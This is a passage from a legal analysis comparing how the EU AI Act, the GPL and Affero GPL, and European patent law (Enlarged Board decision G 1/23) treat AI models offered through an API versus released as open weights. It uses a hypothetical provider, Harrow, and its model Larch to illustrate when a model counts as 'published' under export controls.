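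Under the AI Act, Larch's thirty million subscribers are a reason for more regulation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class, and the Commission can add others under the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is the number of registered end-users. Another is the model's reach. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, officials presume a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

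The Commission also considers factors such as a model's capabilities, so having 10,000 business customers does not alone determine whether a model faces the extra duties. But of two equally capable models below the compute threshold, the one with the popular API is more likely to face them.

Larch would qualify even if it had no subscribers. The American control of 2025 began at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Harrow could try to persuade the Commission that Larch poses no systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept safeguards, such as Harrow's filter, as a reason to remove a model from the class.

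Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the open-source relief either. If Harrow posted Larch's weights for anyone to download, the weights would no longer be subject to the EAR, but Harrow would keep all its European duties. Restricting the weights may achieve little once everyone has them, but assessing the model's risks is as useful after publication as before.

Control of the weights still affects what a provider can do about those risks. For example, the Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market, and the provider could fully comply only if it had kept the weights to itself.

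The EU used this difference when it amended the Act in July 2026, although it left the provisions on market placement, open-source relief and reach unchanged. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans certain AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that can foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. Its recitals suggest that providers who retain effective control, for instance "through a platform or a web interface", could monitor misuse. When users get round the safeguards, the corrections a provider must make depend partly on how it released the system. An API provider and an open-weight developer have both supplied a model, but the law can require more of the API provider because that provider can still intervene.

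### The program on someone else's server

Free-software licences deal with the problem from the other side, by giving users a claim to what the provider has kept.

The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone use, change and share a program, but a person who gives someone else a copy must make the source code available on the same terms. Tying this duty to copies worked well when people ran programs on their own computers, since everyone who used a program had a copy.

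A company can improve an accounting program released under the GPL, run the improved version on its own servers and let thousands of customers use it through a browser. Because the company has given nobody a copy, it can keep its improvements secret. According to the marketing site Martech Zone, version 3 of the GPL specifies that merely interacting with a program over a network, with no transfer of a copy, is not "conveying" it.

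Affero Inc. wrote the *Affero General Public License v1.0 or later* in March 2002 to close this gap. It was a modified GPL with a new section, 2(d), on use over a computer network. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, later wrote its own version, the *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007). Section 13 requires anyone who modifies the program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the modified source code. Linux Magazine's *Free Software Foundation Releases GNU Affero General Public License Version 3* reported that the foundation wanted to encourage communities of users and developers around network software.

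Section 13 entitles the accounting company's customers to the source code because they haven't received a copy of the program. If remote use already counted as receiving a copy, the ordinary GPL would have covered it and section 13 would have been unnecessary. The Remote Access Security Act would fill a similar gap in export law.

Harrow owes its subscribers nothing under these licences, because it trained Larch from scratch. Suppose it had instead started with Alder, an invented open-weight model under the Affero licence, trained it further and sold access to the result. If section 13 applies to weights as it does to programs, Harrow would have to offer each user the source of its modified model.

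It is not clear what counts as a model's source code. The GPL defines source code as the form of a work that people prefer to use when modifying it. Someone who wants to fine-tune a model needs the weights, but someone who wants to rebuild it needs the training data and the training program. The licence also may not bind Harrow at all, because it relies on copyright, and copyright may not protect numbers that a machine produced by training.

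If Harrow had to offer the weights to every subscriber, and anyone could subscribe, the weights would probably meet the EAR's definition of "published". But they would be published because people could download them. API access would only be the reason Harrow had to offer the download.

### A product that nobody else can make

European patent law comes closest to the wording of the EAR. An inventor cannot patent something already in the "state of the art", meaning everything made available to the public before the inventor applied. The rule is meant to stop anyone from monopolizing what the public already has.

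This is easy to apply to a hammer, which a competent toolmaker can examine and copy, but harder to apply to a product with a secret recipe. The patent blog post *G 1/23* (Just Patent Law, 2023) calls the harder case the Coca-Cola question, because people can buy the drink almost anywhere but can't make it themselves.

The European Patent Office's highest judicial body, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, first addressed the problem in opinion G 1/92. Bardehle Pagenberg explains in *G 1/23* that, under that opinion, a product's chemical composition was part of the state of the art if the public could get the product and a skilled person could analyse and reproduce it. IPKat reports in *Non-reproducible commercial products are prior art (G1/23)* (2025) that later decisions disagreed about how exact the reproduction had to be.

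The disagreement became critical in a case about Mitsui Chemicals' patent on a material for sealing solar cells. Before Mitsui applied for the patent, another polymer, ENGAGE 8400, was already on sale and technical publications had described it. But its manufacturer had not disclosed how it was made, so nobody else could reproduce it exactly, according to GJE's *G 1/23*. If that kept ENGAGE 8400 out of the state of the art, the patent office would have to judge Mitsui's invention as though ENGAGE 8400 did not exist.

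On 2 July 2025, the European Patent Office's Enlarged Board of Appeal held in *G 0001/23* (2025) that a marketed product is not excluded from the state of the art merely because skilled people could not analyse and reproduce it. Technical information about the product is also part of the state of the art if the public could get that information before the filing date.

Bernstorff and Carlund, writing for the firms aera and Rouse, explain that the Board considered two readings of the old requirement. One excluded the whole product, and the other excluded only its composition. The Board called the consequences of both "manifestly absurd". Every product depends on starting materials that nobody can make, such as the natural chemical elements, so a strict requirement would have excluded virtually everything. The Board therefore gave "reproduce" a broader meaning, under which obtaining the product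 from the market is enough.

This reasoning fits open weights well. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but outsiders usually can't train the same model again, because its developer has kept the data and many details of the method secret. On the Board's reasoning, the public can have the weights without being able to make them, though people sometimes argue that such a model isn't really open, and for some purposes they may be right. The American definition of "published" leads to the same result as the Board's reasoning.

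Harrow's pocket translator, with its sealed copy of Larch, would probably count as well. A buyer owns the translator, even if nobody can read the weights on its chip. Anything engineers could learn by testing the translator would become part of the state of the art, but the weights would not necessarily.

### Whether the patent reasoning covers a service

Harrow could try to extend the decision to the API. Buyers of ENGAGE 8400 depended on its manufacturer for every bag, just as Larch's subscribers depend on Harrow for every answer. Harrow might argue that its model can be available to the public even if no one else can run it, because the polymer was available even though only one company could make it.

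But the Board still required that people be able to get the product, even if they need not be able to make it. Reddie & Grose's *G1/23 Decision Issued* (2025) describes reproducibility, in the Board's sense, as the ability to obtain and possess the product. Someone who buys a second bag of the polymer has more material to melt, test or mix with something else, while someone who opens a second Larch account gets more answers but not the weights. The case concerned physical goods, so applying it to a remote service is an inference, but that inference favours treating the answers as available and the weights as private.

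The service can still matter to patents, because European law also recognises public use as a way of making something available. Suppose Larch shows its users that it finds a fault by running their program repeatedly, with a different line removed each time. A rival could not then patent that method as new, because anyone could have learned it by subscribing. The same might be true of a hidden feature that a skilled user could work out. Researchers used the API for GPT-3.5 Turbo to discover the length of one of the model's internal lists of numbers, and a patent examiner might treat that length as available to the public, but would have no reason to treat billions of undiscovered weights the same way.

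A patent office also considers only what the public had before the application was filed. If Harrow sells Larch in March and shuts it down in April, whatever the public could learn in March still counts against an application filed in May, so Harrow's power to cut users off makes no difference. An export official has to consider what people will be able to do next year, so that power is very important.

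### Users, copies and monopolies

The table shows how these rules treat the two main ways of offering a model. The rows on licences assume that the developer modified someone else's model and that the licence applies to weights.

| Rule | Developer sells API access | Developer posts the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: placing on the market | Counts | Counts |
| AI Act: open-source relief | Unavailable | Available if the licence qualifies and the model has no systemic risk |
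| Ordinary GPL: duty to share source | Does not arise | Arises |
| Affero GPL: duty to share source | Arises | Arises |
| European patents: what the public has | The answers and what users can learn from the service | The weights too |

The AI Act counts access because it protects people who use a model or are harmed by its use, and they can face many of the same risks wherever the weights are. The Free Software Foundation wanted people to be able to study, change and share programs. They can't do that through a website, so the Affero licence treats remote use as a reason to offer them the source. Patent judges protect the public from losing what it already has, so they must identify what it could obtain or learn.

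The best comparison for export law depends on what the government is trying to withhold. If it wants to keep Larch's answers from certain buyers, as Commerce apparently did with Fable 5, the European definition of supply "for distribution or use" is a useful model, though it would help the government restrict the API and would not help Harrow. If the government wants to keep copies of Larch from those buyers, the licences and the patent decisions are closer comparisons, because both distinguish using a thing from obtaining it.

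The EAR's publication test most resembles patent law, because both depend on what the public already has. If a patent office wrongly decides that the public already had an invention, an inventor loses a patent, but if BIS made the same mistake about Larch, Harrow could lawfully send the weights to buyers the control was meant to exclude. BIS could not get those copies back by correcting its decision.
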